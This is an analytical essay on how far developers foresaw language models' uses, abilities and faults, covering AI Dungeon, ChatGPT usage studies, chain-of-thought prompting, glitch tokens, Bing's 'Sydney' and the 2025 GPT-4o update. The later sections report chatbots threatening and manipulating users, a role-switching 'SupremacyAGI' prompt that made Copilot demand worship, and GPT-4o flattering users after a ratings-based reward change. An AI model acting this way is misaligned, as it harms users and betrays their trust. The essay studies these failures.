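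The table compares these lists with two later records. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the first two years of the API. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a study of ChatGPT conversations by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. Percentages are shares of ChatGPT messages between May 2024 and June 2025, unless the table gives another date.

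| Use | In the forecasts? | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 2019, 2020 | 24 percent in mid-2025 |
| Looking up information | 2020 | 24 percent in mid-2025 |
| Conversation with a chatbot | 2019 | ChatGPT, with 700 million weekly users by July 2025 |
| Programming | 2020, after people had tried it with GPT-2 | 4.2 percent |
| Games and role play | 2020, after people had tried it with GPT-2 | 0.4 percent; AI Dungeon |
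| Tutoring and teaching | Only under "answering questions" | 10.2 percent |
| Relationships and personal reflection | No | 1.9 percent |
| Fake news and propaganda | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI's main fear; it published no count |
| Spam | 2019, 2020 | Promotions for dubious medical products |
| Fraudulent student essays | 2020 | No separate figure |
| Acting out racist fantasies | No | Found among users of GPT-3 by 2022 |
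| Sexual stories about children | No | Found in AI Dungeon by 2021 |

OpenAI foresaw most of the large categories of ordinary use, though how impressive that is depends on how broadly one reads its forecasts. Chatterji and colleagues class 49 percent of messages as "asking", meaning that the user wants information or advice, and a broad reading of the forecast "answering questions" would cover all of them. On a narrower reading, the forecasts have a striking gap in education. The GPT-3 paper foresaw students cheating with the model but did not mention students learning from it, which became one of ChatGPT's main uses. Some requests for tutoring may be attempts to cheat, and Chatterji and colleagues do not separate them.

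### The misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it met

OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, in which a government or other group spreads misleading political content under false identities. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI wrote that it had not anticipated some of these misuses, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. It gave two examples, spam for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies, but did not say whether it had anticipated either one. Spam had been on its lists of possible misuses since 2019, so OpenAI had probably foreseen it and underestimated how common it would be. OpenAI seems less likely to have foreseen the racist role play. Its 2019 list included abusive content, but as something people would post on social media, whereas role play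 may have no audience beyond the person typing.

The wrong emphasis affected OpenAI's safeguards. People who ran earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of text GPT-3 could produce for customers. It then tried longer outputs with a few customers and found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

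OpenAI also admitted that it had not foreseen its own use of GPT-3 as a product. When it began work on the model, it thought of it as an internal research project and filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have done for a product.

This account is unusually frank for a company describing its own product, and OpenAI wrote it nine months before ChatGPT drew wide attention to such questions. But OpenAI did not break down the hundreds of cases, so outsiders cannot tell how wrong its forecast was. The cases it caught may also be a poor sample, because someone advertising pills in bulk is easier to notice than a competent propagandist trying to look like an ordinary customer. Influence operations may have been rarer than OpenAI feared, or it may have missed them.

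### AI Dungeon

The game AI Dungeon shows how a use that a developer has approved can turn into one it has not. Nick Walton, then at Brigham Young University, built the first version with GPT-2 in March 2019. A player types what a character does or says, and the model writes what happens next. Walton's company, Latitude, launched the game that December. According to Simonite's WIRED article *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and cited the game in its marketing as an example of what the technology could do. Latitude was testing GPT-3 with players by August, Publishers Weekly reported in *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). Members of the public could therefore use GPT-3 through a game while most programmers were still on a waiting list.

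Players soon went beyond fantasy adventures. The game gave them what Ganguli and colleagues call "backdoor access to GPT-3", through which some of them discovered step-by-step prompting. Others wrote sexual stories, some of them involving children. Latitude had not intended to police players' stories and preferred to give people ways to avoid content they did not want, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. OpenAI objected when it learned that players were producing text that could count as child sexual abuse material. In April 2021 Latitude updated the game to control the stories more closely, which angered many of its players.

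Some of this was foreseeable from OpenAI's earlier publications. The GPT-3 paper named game stories as a use and warned that the model reproduced prejudices from the internet text it had learned from. Anyone who knew what that text contained could have guessed that GPT-3 would write about sex. The published forecasts do not mention that players would want sexual content in a fantasy game, or that some would include children in it. By March 2022 OpenAI had built software to detect erotic content, and it wrote that such content tended to accompany other misuse. It had evidently learned this from experience with customers, most likely with AI Dungeon, though it did not name the game.

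OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before it let them use GPT-3 in a product. Such a review can determine most of what the model will do in a program that sorts invoices. But AI Dungeon accepted any sentence a player typed, so approving it as a fantasy game did little to limit how people used it.

### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

Until 2025 the public had little direct evidence of what people did with chatbots. Surveys asked people to describe their own habits, which they may remember badly or prefer not to admit. Chatterji and colleagues instead sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. A program removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. None of the researchers read the conversations. They checked the method by comparing the model's classifications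 with people's judgements on a public collection of chats.

The largest group, about 29 percent of messages, was "practical guidance", which includes tutoring, how-to advice, and help with health and fitness. Use also changed so much in a year that a forecast accurate in 2024 could have been very inaccurate by the following summer. Writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of messages between July 2024 and July 2025, while requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later, mainly because existing users changed their habits.

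Users sent more messages as the months passed, regardless of when they had joined. The researchers attribute this partly to better models and partly to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". If they are right, developers could not have observed many uses by the day of release because those uses did not yet exist, even where the model could already do the task. The study does not show how much of the growth came from each cause.

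Anthropic's researchers had published a similar study of Claude earlier in 2025, using a system called Clio that sorts conversations into thousands of topics. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 33 percent of work-related conversations with Claude concerned programming. On ChatGPT, programming, mathematics and data analysis made up just over 10 percent of work-related messages in July 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counted any conversation that might involve a task from someone's job. Chatterji and colleagues think the gap is partly due to the two products having different types of users. A developer could know its model's abilities thoroughly and still fail to predict its uses if it misjudged who its customers would be.

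### Personal advice and companionship

People also talk to chatbots about their relationships, or simply for company. The early documents don't discuss this, though some mention chatbots. OpenAI predicted "more capable dialogue agents" in February 2019, and by November Solaiman and colleagues had listed chatbots under entertainment. The broader-impacts section of the GPT-3 paper covers misuse, bias and energy consumption, but not people who confide in a model or come to depend on it. By March 2022 OpenAI had software for detecting text about self-harm, so it had at least recognised that the subject would come up. That software could not measure how many people were turning to a chatbot instead of a friend or a doctor.

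Staff may have discussed companionship without publishing anything, but these documents contain no forecast of emotional reliance on the models.

Estimates of how often people use chatbots for therapy and companionship differ widely. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent of messages and games and role play at 0.4 percent. Zao-Sanders estimated in 2025 that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI, based on examples he collected by hand from online articles and forums such as Reddit. Chatterji and colleagues object that such a sample is probably unrepresentative. That seems reasonable, since people may be more inclined to post about a chatbot that consoled them after a divorce than about one that shortened an email.

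The 1.9 percent figure may be too low for the question people usually have in mind. The sample leaves out users who gave their age as under 18, people who had not logged in and conversations that users had deleted, and people may well delete their most personal conversations more often than others. The figure also excludes "greetings and chitchat" and advice on health and self-care, which are separate categories. Because it is a share of messages, it does not show how many people use ChatGPT in this way or how heavily any of them rely on it. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 1.9 percent is about 50 million messages a day.

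OpenAI was slow to publish any measurement of this. Chatterji and colleagues' sample begins in May 2024, almost a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch, and their paper appeared in September 2025. They cite one other study of emotional use of ChatGPT, also from 2025. They adapted their categories from a tool that OpenAI's research teams already used, so the company may have had earlier, unreleased figures.

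### Does a general-purpose product need a list of uses?

One reply is that nobody should expect a developer to predict uses. A company that sells paper does not list what people will write on it, and much of a language model's value comes from uses its maker would never have thought of. A list can even do harm by drawing attention to the wrong danger, as OpenAI's limit on the length of texts did. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends an alternative it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems and learning from what people do with each.

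The reply is persuasive against the demand for a complete list, but it leaves out that the same fault can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Suppose a model invents a fact in one reply out of 50. A novelist may not mind, while someone asking about the dose of a medicine could end up in hospital. A developer that knew the exact error rate still could not tell how much harm to expect unless it also knew roughly how many people would ask about medicines. Similarly, flattery like that produced by a 2025 update to GPT-4o is a bigger problem for someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than for someone who wants a birthday poem.

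OpenAI accepted this reasoning from early on. Its documentation for GPT-2, quoted in Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, advised against any use that requires the text to be true, because the model could not distinguish fact from fiction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, stated that in many fields people should use language models "only with great care, or not at all". OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, from June 2022, recommended that developers publish safety advice for particular uses. Later models make fewer mistakes than GPT-2, so the old advice may not apply to them unchanged. Still, by mid-2025 almost a quarter of ChatGPT messages were for looking up information, which requires the text to be true.

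With the API, OpenAI could act on such concerns by refusing some applications and cutting off customers who broke the rules. Nobody has to explain what they want before typing into a free chat window, so the developer has to think about uses in advance or find them by watching a small group first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that even a gradual release can miss uses, and proposes that a neutral outside body choose who gets early access so that the group is more varied. OpenAI relied partly on friends and relatives of its staff to test ChatGPT before launch. It would have been more likely to learn that people wanted a tutor or someone to confide in if the testers had included schoolchildren, their teachers and people living alone.

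## Which abilities did users find before the developers?

In a handful of documented cases, users seem to have found an ability that the developer had not noticed. This is different from finding a new use for a known ability. For example, OpenAI may not have expected a pupil to use ChatGPT as a tutor, but it knew that the model could explain fractions. The best-known case of users finding an ability began with people playing AI Dungeon in the summer of 2020.

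### How players got GPT-3 to do sums

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and gave the first outside programmers access in June. The researchers had tested the model's arithmetic by showing it a few solved problems followed by a new one and checking its answer. GPT-3 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers but got only about 29 percent of two-digit multiplications right.

In July 2020, AI Dungeon players found that GPT-3 could solve sums it failed when asked for the answer outright if they had a character in a fictional conversation work through the problem one step at a time. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), an essay by a pseudonymous writer who tried GPT-3 in its first weeks, describes the method. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists some of the earliest examples, which come from the message board 4chan. In one, the character is Holo, a wolf goddess from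 a Japanese fantasy series. The directory also lists two posts by a user called kleptid, both dated 17 July 2020.

An economics blog post from that same month supports the date people later remembered. Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020) printed a reader's email about players who were using custom prompts to ask GPT-3 about matters outside the game.

The method was unreliable at first. One early user got GPT-3 to add up a list by asking it how to divide the job into parts and then running the parts in separate sessions. One session returned the first number on the list and another kept the running total. The model still got larger additions wrong, and the user almost gave up several times. Someone else pasted the opening question into AI Dungeon and got a muddled reply. These users had observed the ability but had not measured how often it worked.

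### Why writing out the steps helps

GPT-3 does a fixed amount of calculation for each token (usually a word or part of a word) it produces. If it has to multiply 23 by 47 and give the answer at once, it has nowhere to keep intermediate results. If it first writes that 20 times 47 is 940 and 3 times 47 is 141, it can read those numbers back and only has to add them to get 1,081. Gwern suggests that models did not do this unprompted because people seldom show their working in the text the models learned to imitate.

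Gwern illustrates the benefit with a simple calculation. Suppose that a problem takes *n* steps, that the model gets each step right with probability *P*, and that one mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

$$P^n$$

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will solve a five-step problem about 59 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will solve the problem about 95 percent of the time. A prompt that breaks the problem into easier parts can raise the model's accuracy on each step, and so greatly improve the final score. Gwern thinks a model might have to be more than ten times the size to get the same improvement from scale.

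The calculation may also explain why small models gain so little. If a prompt raises a weak model's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent per step, its chance of getting all five steps right only rises from 8 to 17 percent. Gwern estimates that the method starts to work at about 80 billion weights.

These percentages are illustrative rather than measured. Real steps are not independent, and a model sometimes notices and corrects a mistake. The written steps also may not show how the model reached its answer. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that models trained to write out their reasoning are more accurate, but that the text "isn't necessarily faithful" to what happens inside them.

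### Did OpenAI already know?

In January 2022, a year and a half after the players found the method, Wei and colleagues at Google gave it its usual name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They showed models eight problems with written-out solutions before asking a new one. On a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM, from 18 to 57 percent. That May, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" was often enough without worked examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, the sentence raised the score of a later version of GPT-3 from 18 to 79 percent.

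The journalist Alex Reisner gives the players slightly too much credit in his April 2026 Atlantic article, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"*, which argues that the industry is copying their trick. In 2017, Ling and colleagues had already trained a model to write out its reasoning for algebra problems. The players discovered that a general-purpose model could do this without special training. The reasoning models sold since 2024 also needed much more than a prompt, since developers trained them extensively to produce useful steps.

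The GPT-3 paper is the best evidence that OpenAI did not know of the ability in May 2020. The researchers examined the model's wrong answers closely enough to notice that it sometimes failed to carry a 1. They were also presenting the model's abilities to other scientists, so they would have had good reason to include a prompt that improved its arithmetic if they had known of one.

By October 2021, OpenAI had measured the benefit of having the model write out its solutions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on school mathematics. It solved about 21 percent of the problems when it wrote out a full solution and about 5 percent when it gave only the answer. This was three months before Google's paper and a month before OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API. OpenAI therefore knew of the benefit before GPT-3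 was open to general sign-up, but AI Dungeon's players had found it more than a year earlier.

OpenAI may have foreseen the ability by July 2020, but nothing it had published by then shows that it had observed it. Some people think that staff at the companies had the idea much earlier. One participant in a later online argument about the pace of AI progress claimed that researchers had discussed it many times and that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try it. Another replied that several accounts traced it to AI Dungeon. The first claim is plausible, but the participant gave no dates, and the researchers may have discussed the idea without testing it.

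### A test that GPT-3 seemed to fail

A user also found an ability that OpenAI had missed in its published tests of GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper reported 49 percent accuracy, no better than chance, on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In a 2020 notebook listed in Gwern's directory, the user got 69 percent with a different prompt.

This is unusually good evidence that a developer had missed an ability, because OpenAI had looked for it, failed to find it and published the failure. The size of the improvement is less certain, since the user's score came from the practice questions, and a prompt reworded repeatedly to raise the score on one set of questions may get a lower score on another.

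### Dario Amodei's recollection

Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research when it developed GPT-3, told a conference in 2023 that the company had not anticipated some of the model's abilities. During training, OpenAI found that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python code. Only after outsiders had access did it learn, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of a model's abilities. His remarks come from a news report quoted in Andy Matuschak's notes, under the heading *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*.

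The tweet may have been by Sharif Shameem, a programmer who showed in July 2020 that GPT-3 could turn a description such as "5 buttons, each with a random color" into working code for a web page, though the code sometimes needed small repairs.

Amodei was in a position to know, and he was admitting a gap in his own team's knowledge. But he said this about three years later, and the example is less surprising than it sounds. OpenAI's published list of applications shows that it had foreseen GPT-3 writing code, and it had seen the model write Python. It had missed a particular language and kind of program. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how narrowly one defines an ability, as with the arithmetic and flattery in the first section.

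His other two examples, abilities in Italian and Python, also surprised the developers, but the developers found these themselves before release.

### Chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct through its API. OpenAI meant the model for completing text and following single instructions, not for conversation, and did not advertise it as a chess player. Within days, the programmer Grant Slatton reported that it played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. He had given it the moves in the notation chess databases use, so it continued the record of a game.

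The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher then tested the model against chess engines. He estimated its rating at about 1750 and found that it made an illegal move in 16 percent of games. OpenAI's chat models at the time, including GPT-4, were much less likely to finish a game without an illegal move. Users who had tried chess only in ChatGPT would have had little reason to expect Acher's result.

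OpenAI may have expected its models to play chess well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues), which OpenAI researchers published in December 2023, used chess puzzles in an experiment. An appendix mentions that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI would have had little reason to select games this way unless it wanted the model to learn from good moves.

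The appendix is about GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from the same games. Collecting games also does not show that anyone tested how well the model played. Still, users were the first to say publicly that the model could play chess, which is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not know.

### Finding where a photograph was taken

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could crop and enlarge images while working on a question, to ChatGPT's paying users. By the next day, people were posting examples of it using details such as a menu or the style of a building to work out where a photograph had been taken. TechCrunch reported on the craze that day, pointing out that someone could use the model to find a stranger's home and that OpenAI's safety report on o3 did not discuss this.

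OpenAI replied the same day. It said that the model's skill with images could help with accessibility, research and emergencies, that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information, and that it watched for abuse. It did not claim to be surprised, and it had little reason to be. Its September 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images, described tests of whether the model could name the city in a photograph. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the ability and measured it in an older model. It had not told the public how much better o3 was, and it did not say in its reply whether it had checked.

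Users have continued to make such discoveries. In a 2026 article listed in Gwern's directory, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that an AI identified her from only 150 words of her writing.

### How strong are the cases?

| Ability | Outsiders get the model | Users report the ability | What OpenAI had done by then | Evidence that OpenAI did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in written steps | June 2020 | July 2020 | Measured arithmetic without steps | Fairly strong |
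| Comparing word meanings | June 2020 | 2020 | Measured it and found none | Strong |
| Web pages in JavaScript | June 2020 | Probably July 2020 | Foreseen code completion; observed Python | Moderate: a senior insider's memory |
| Chess at club level | September 2023 | September 2023 | Probably chosen strong games for training GPT-4 | Weak |
| Locating photographs | April 2025 | April 2025 | Measured it in an earlier model | Weak |

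The three stronger cases all concern GPT-3, and in the two later cases OpenAI had already worked on the subject. This could mean developers have become better at exploring their models. GPT-3 was a new kind of system, and its makers had little experience of prompting it. By 2025, companies employed people to look for abilities and had several years of users' conversations to learn from.

Five cases, all from one company, cannot establish such a trend, though. They are known because they were surprising or amusing enough to spread. A user who finds that a model is good at reading knitting patterns may never mention it, and nobody writes a news story about an ability that staff found first and put in the launch announcement. The cases show that users sometimes find an ability before the developer does, but not how often.

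### Can developers predict abilities before training a model?

Users would have less to discover if developers could forecast a model's abilities from smaller versions. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that they could, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Their main example was GPT-3's score on three-digit addition, which rose from under 1 percent to 8 percent and then to 80 percent as the model grew.

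Ganguli and colleagues give two other examples. One is Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, which took a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. All versions with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30 percent, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60 percent. The other is a set of Google models that wrote computer programs. The share of their programs that solved a given problem hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in the number of weights, then rose from 6 to 13 percent when the number doubled from 68 to 138 billion. The researchers compare predicting such jumps to predicting the weather, which is harder for a particular day than for a season.

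Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. As in Gwern's calculation, if the answer to a sum has several digits and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden rise in the score.

GPT-3's addition scores can illustrate this. Suppose that every answer has three digits and that the model has the same, independent chance of getting each digit right. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent then correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. The improvement is still large, but it begins while the score for whole answers is close to zero. OpenAI also trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion weights, so the results cannot show how abruptly the ability appeared.

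Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of whether it was exactly right, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed jumps occurred under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks or none for a multiple-choice answer.

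The objection explains many of the curves, but the abilities are still sudden for users, because an accountant cannot use a sum with only two of its three digits right. There is also evidence that scoring is not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain point, even with smoother scores.

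### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI put prediction to the test with GPT-4. According to its technical report of March 2023, the company forecast how well the model would write short Python programs before it had finished training it. The forecast used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI assumed that results would follow the formula

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha \, C^{-k}$$

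Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *P* is a set of programming problems, and *α* and *k* are positive numbers that OpenAI estimated from the small models. The left-hand side is the average negative logarithm of the pass rate. This average is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. If it is 2 for a small model (a typical pass rate of 14 percent) and halves with every tenfold increase in computing power, the typical pass rate rises to 37 percent after one increase, 61 percent after two and 78 percent after three.

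OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's ability, which it recorded in advance, was accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only if small models already solve each problem at least occasionally, because nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate of zero. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems.

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a test called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, ignoring whether it paid off. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so a prediction based on it would have misled OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

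### Newer forecasts

Meta used a two-step version of this approach for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models. It first used small models to predict how much probability the largest one would assign to the correct answers in a science exam, then converted this into an expected score. The forecast spanned a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power and was only slightly too low.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about 100 existing models instead of training new ones. They found that a few underlying measures of general ability accounted for most of the differences in the models' test scores. With these measures, they could predict several apparently sudden abilities from weaker models, as well as how much a model would gain from step-by-step prompting. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*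 (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task to see whether an ability was close to appearing. In some cases they could predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, a much shorter range than OpenAI's or Meta's predictions covered.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend only 39 percent of the time. Small changes to an experiment's setup could change the trend completely. The successful forecasts by OpenAI and Meta may therefore make performance look more predictable than it usually is, since each company chose which forecasts to publish.

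All of these methods also require someone to choose the task and the prompt. Step-by-step prompting is a difficult case for them. Gwern points out that as models get larger, their scores can stay flat with ordinary prompts but rise steeply when they write out their steps. A developer who plotted only the ordinary scores would have predicted no improvement. One who tried step-by-step prompting on GPT-2 would probably have seen no benefit, because that model was far too small. Ruan and colleagues could predict the gain because they already knew about step-by-step prompting.

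Leading models still do much better when they write out their steps. Woodruff and colleagues estimated in 2026 that, without written steps, these models succeed half the time on problems about three minutes long. A forecast based only on such answers would badly underestimate what the models can do.

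## Which faults appeared after release, and had the developers seen them?

Faults are usually better documented than abilities, because a company that withdraws or restricts a model usually has to explain why, and journalists look for employees who objected. An outsider can sometimes tell from these records whether anyone at the company had seen the fault before the public did. If nobody had, the company's tests were too narrow. If staff had seen it and the company released the model anyway, the tests had worked but the company had misjudged the result.

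### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

In the winter of 2022–23, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across a fault that OpenAI appears never to have seen, while studying how models represent words. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, which had 50,257 entries for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The model then represents each token as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, where tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the tokens into clusters by position and looked up the token nearest the middle of each cluster. They kept getting the same few strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", which were unrelated to the clusters and lay near the centre of the full set of tokens.

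The researchers learned little from an internet search, so they asked ChatGPT, which repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" back as "distribute". They then asked an older version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, discarded those it got right and gave the remaining few thousand to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments that ChatGPT completed, turning "ysics" into "physics", for example. When the researchers asked the older model to repeat the other 133 or so, it replied with evasions, unrelated words or insults ("You're a jerk"). For one string it replied "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often, although the researchers had turned off the random choice of words and should have got the same reply every time.

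This happens because developers build the tokenizer's list from one collection of text and may train the model on a different one. A string that is common in the first collection gets its own token. If it hardly occurs in the second, the model gets almost no training on that token and responds to it more or less at random. Several of the strings were usernames from a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes an automatic way to find such tokens and reports them in models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Cohere as well. Google's Gemma team fixed a related tokenizer error after hearing from the two researchers.

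Ordinary tests would have missed the fault because testers write in ordinary language, where these strings are about as rare as in the training text. Someone would have had to type a stranger's username and ask the model to repeat it. But the list of tokens is finite, and two outsiders checked all of it, so OpenAI could have found the strings easily if anyone there had thought to look. The outsiders' final list had 141 strings, about 0.3 percent of the vocabulary.

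Nothing on the public record suggests that OpenAI had foreseen, observed, measured or disclosed this fault, which dated back to GPT-2. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT no longer reacted to the strings in the same way, so the repair apparently took only days. Since the fault had lasted four years despite being so easy to repair, probably nobody had noticed it, although staff might have noticed it and thought it too trivial to fix.

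### Bing's chatbot "Sydney"

Microsoft received complaints about its Bing chatbot more than two months before the chatbot became notorious. The company had begun testing the chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude. It had argued with the user and kept returning to an imaginary battle between its creator and someone called Sophia (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*). It called the user "irrelevant and doomed". When asked how to give feedback, it replied, "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior." Another user told Microsoft to fix the chatbot or remove it. The customer service representative on the forum did not seem to understand the complaint (Matsakis, 2023, *Early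 testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*).

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and admitted users from a waiting list. Within days, these users were posting similar exchanges. In one, quoted in *Bing* (Willison, 2023), the chatbot promised not to harm a user "unless you harm me first". On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked to it for two hours. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot told him it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

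Microsoft replied in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on what it had learned in the first week. In chats of 15 or more questions, it wrote, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit the intended tone. Microsoft offered two explanations. A very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes copies the tone of the messages it receives. The company thought that most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. It later limited chats to five questions, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*

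In the same post, Microsoft wrote that people had found a purpose for the chatbot that "we didn't fully envision", which was chatting to learn about the world in general or for "social entertainment". Microsoft was describing this use, not admitting that the hostile replies were new to it. This use may have helped to expose the fault, because someone who chats for fun can go on for two hours and reach the point where the replies go wrong, while someone who wants a train time stops after a question or two.

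Accounts conflict on what Microsoft knew. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its web services, wrote on 19 February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases. Bloomberg (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix such replies, which would mean that at least some engineers knew of them. But the Microsoft spokesperson it quoted said only that insights from the earlier tests had helped the company's work on the new Bing.

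OpenAI, which supplied the model, seems to have expected problems. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged further training first, partly out of concern that the chatbot would give inaccurate or bizarre replies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired that the company had first built a "safety harness" around the model, and suggested that Microsoft could not have tested some real-world prompts in a laboratory, according to an article reposted by HKCERT, a Hong Kong computer security centre. That may be true of particular prompts, but Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the laboratory, and users in those tests had reported the problem.

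How much Microsoft should have learned from the complaints from India depends on which model those users had. Microsoft said the chatbot in the early trials was an older one. According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, summarising a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft first denied having tested GPT-4 with Bing users in India and then confirmed it. Neither report establishes which model the user who complained in November was talking to. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had a direct warning about the model it was about to launch; otherwise, the warning was about a predecessor.

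I would class the fault as observed, because testers saw it and described it on Microsoft's website. There is no public evidence that anyone measured how often it occurred in long chats. Microsoft did not disclose the fault before the preview, and did not at first say that it had run a trial in India. The people who approved the launch may not have known about the fault, which is a different failure from knowing and launching anyway. If OpenAI's warning reached them, they had at least been told that bizarre replies were likely.

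Microsoft can fairly say that the preview was a test and not yet a public release. Both companies said they shared the technology partly to get this kind of feedback. But the preview had users in 169 countries, and Microsoft planned to admit millions more within weeks.

A year later, in February 2024, a Reddit user found a question that produced a similar character in Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to Bing's chatbot. The question was worded as if the chatbot were now called SupremacyAGI and people were legally required to worship it. Copilot then demanded obedience and threatened users with torture. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model learns to continue text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it, and that later training teaches it to stay in the character of a helpful assistant. A leading question or a very long conversation can make it switch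 to another character. Microsoft called the prompt an "exploit" and blocked it within days. It may not have seen this prompt before, but after Sydney it had good reason to expect this kind of reply.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. This is the best-documented case of a company giving favourable numbers more weight than a warning. The new version praised users and their ideas regardless of merit, which researchers call sycophancy. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The update could also encourage anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

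OpenAI explained the cause in two post-mortems, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed three days later. OpenAI's training rewards replies for qualities such as being correct, helpful and safe. For this update the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and gave it newer data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

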